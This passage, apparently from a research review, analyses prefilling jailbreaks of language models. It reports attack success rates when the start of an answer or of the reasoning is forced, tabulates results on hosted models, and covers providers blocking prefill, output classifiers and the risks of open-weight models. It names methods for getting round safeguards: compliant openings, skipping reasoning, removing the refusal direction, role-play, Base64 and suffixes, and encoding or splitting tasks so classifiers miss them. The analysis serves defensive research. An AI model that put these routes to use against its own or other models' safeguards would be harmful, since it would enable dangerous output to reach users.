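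The two figures for the answer, 99% and 35.2%, differ so much partly because Struppek and colleagues allowed 115 attempts per request with many kinds of opening. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B can also recover after a forced compliant start in the answer position. In a printed example, it wrote some harmful text, then noted that the request broke its policy and refused.

On this evidence, reasoning protects GPT-OSS when it takes place, and the opening of the answer still matters greatly when it doesn't. An attacker who skips the reasoning also gets a less capable model. GPT-OSS-120B normally scored 96.2% on a mathematics test, but most kinds of prefilled text in the answer lowered its score by 10 to 54 points. Struppek and colleagues point out that this loss may matter less for the many harmful requests that depend on factual knowledge.

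In several other reasoning models, successful attacks produced nearly all the harmful content in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the visible answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these attacks as successes because the reasoning contained organised, detailed instructions. That is reasonable for an open-weight model, because its user can read the reasoning as well as the answer. A refusal at the start of the visible answer therefore no longer guarantees that the whole output is safe.

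The standard phrase is much less effective than it used to be. Across six large recent models, a general promise to help succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests, openings that named the topic on 47.1%, and the most effective kind on 73.7%. Better-chosen words can still work on reasoning models. Text tailored to the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next succeeded on 54.8% of requests, 22.4 points more than the best general-purpose kind.

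### Prefilling through a provider's interface

Users of a hosted model can write the start of its answer only if the provider allows it. The January 2026 study tested its passage on several commercial models, and the table shows the results on AdvBench.

| Model and interface | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, text completion | 40.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat with a prefix | 1.7% | 59.6% |
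| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.7% | 1.2% |

(The paper's text credits the 83.9% to Gemini 3 Pro, but its table gives it to Gemini 3 Flash.)

DeepSeek's chat interface gives the clearest positive result because it officially accepted a prefix. The text-completion interface is a poor test of openings because it gives the model plain text without the usual chat layout and already produced unsafe answers to two requests in five.

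Claude Sonnet 4.5 also officially accepted prefilled text, but the attack rarely worked on it. So a compliant opening of this kind was not enough to produce harmful answers on that service, though the study tried only one style of opening. For the GPT, Gemini and Grok models, the researchers sent messages in the format that Claude uses. OpenAI's software may have treated the prefilled text as an earlier, finished message. If so, the low figures for the GPT models don't measure how those models continue a compliant opening.

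Anthropic once recommended that developers use prefilling to enforce a format or keep a character consistent (*Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*), but it has since withdrawn the feature from its newer models. By April 2026, the software company Agno was adapting its product because Claude 4.6 and later models did not support prefilling, including when customers reached them through Amazon's or Google's cloud services (*Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, 2026).

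Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that, on Claude Fable 5.1, a request with a prefilled answer returns an error and users cannot turn reasoning off. Prefilling can also return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Reasoning is also always on in Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, although the model determines how much it reasons.

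Claude's reasoning is also harder to tamper with. The service returns it encrypted, and when a developer sends it back, the service checks that the earlier conversation is unchanged, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. This check applies to every account on Fable 5.2 but only to newer accounts on several other models. Anthropic introduced the check to stop competitors from copying Claude's abilities, but the encryption should also make it difficult for a developer to insert reasoning that Claude didn't write.

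Not all other companies had made the same choice. The January 2026 study lists prefix or text-completion features at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, though those providers may have changed their rules since.

An attacker who can't prefill the answer has to get the model to write the opening, usually after reasoning that the attacker doesn't control. None of these studies tested a hosted model released after 2025, so they don't show how current Claude, GPT or Gemini models would continue a compliant opening.

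### Classifiers that read the input and output

A hosted service can also run classifiers, separate models that check for prohibited content. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as models with classifiers that can decline a request. A refusal can come before any output or partway through an answer. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, classifiers have been able to interrupt an answer as it is written since Claude 4.

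Suppose that the user receives a harmful answer only if the model writes one and the classifiers miss it. Then

P(harm reaches the user | x, a) = P(harm | x, a) × m(a)

where m(a) is the share of harmful answers that the classifiers miss under attack a. Suppose a suffix raises the model's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 50%, but the classifiers miss only 4% of them. The user then gets a harmful answer 2% of the time.

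The opening has little effect on m(a) because a classifier that reads the whole output can judge the instructions themselves. It can recognize dangerous chemistry whether the answer starts with "Sure, here is" or "I cannot". An input classifier depends on the opening even less, since it can act before the model has written anything.

Other attacks could increase m(a). An encoded answer may be unreadable to the classifier, and each part of a split task may look harmless on its own. Classifiers can also respond to surface cues, as judge models do, so an odd opening might sometimes affect them. A classifier that interrupts an answer may act after some harmful text has reached the user. Anthropic tells developers to discard such partial output, but an attacker would presumably keep it.

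Classifiers also complicate research on hosted models, because a refusal may come from a classifier instead of the model. Only the model's own refusals are evidence about its opening tokens. Anthropic's interface gives both kinds of refusal the same stop reason, but according to a guide to its classifiers, an additional field identifies the classifier when one has blocked the request. A researcher would need to record that field before using refusals from current Claude models to study how far their safety training reaches.

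### Open-weight and hosted exposure

The user of an open-weight model controls everything that a hosted service can restrict. They can write the start of the answer or the reasoning, skip the reasoning, remove the refusal direction, fine-tune the model, or turn off any classifier that came with it. As Struppek and colleagues note, developers of these models therefore have to rely mainly on the model's own training. The depth of that training matters most for open-weight models, because users can easily force an opening and nothing else checks the answer.

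An open-weight model is less exposed to jailbreaks when a company hosts it, blocks prefilling and adds classifiers. But anyone who downloads the model can avoid these restrictions by running their own copy.

Blocking prefilling doesn't stop attacks that use only the prompt. Among 56 jailbreak methods in the January 2026 study, role-play, instructions that dictate or restrict the answer, and GCG suffixes were the most effective on recent open-weight models. AIM, which was already circulating in 2023, succeeded every time on Gemma-3-27B and Ministral-3-14B, both released in 2025. Methods that used Base64 more than quadrupled the success rate on the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. These tests didn't hold the opening of the answer or the reasoning fixed, so we can't tell how much of the attacks' success on newer models depends on the first tokens.
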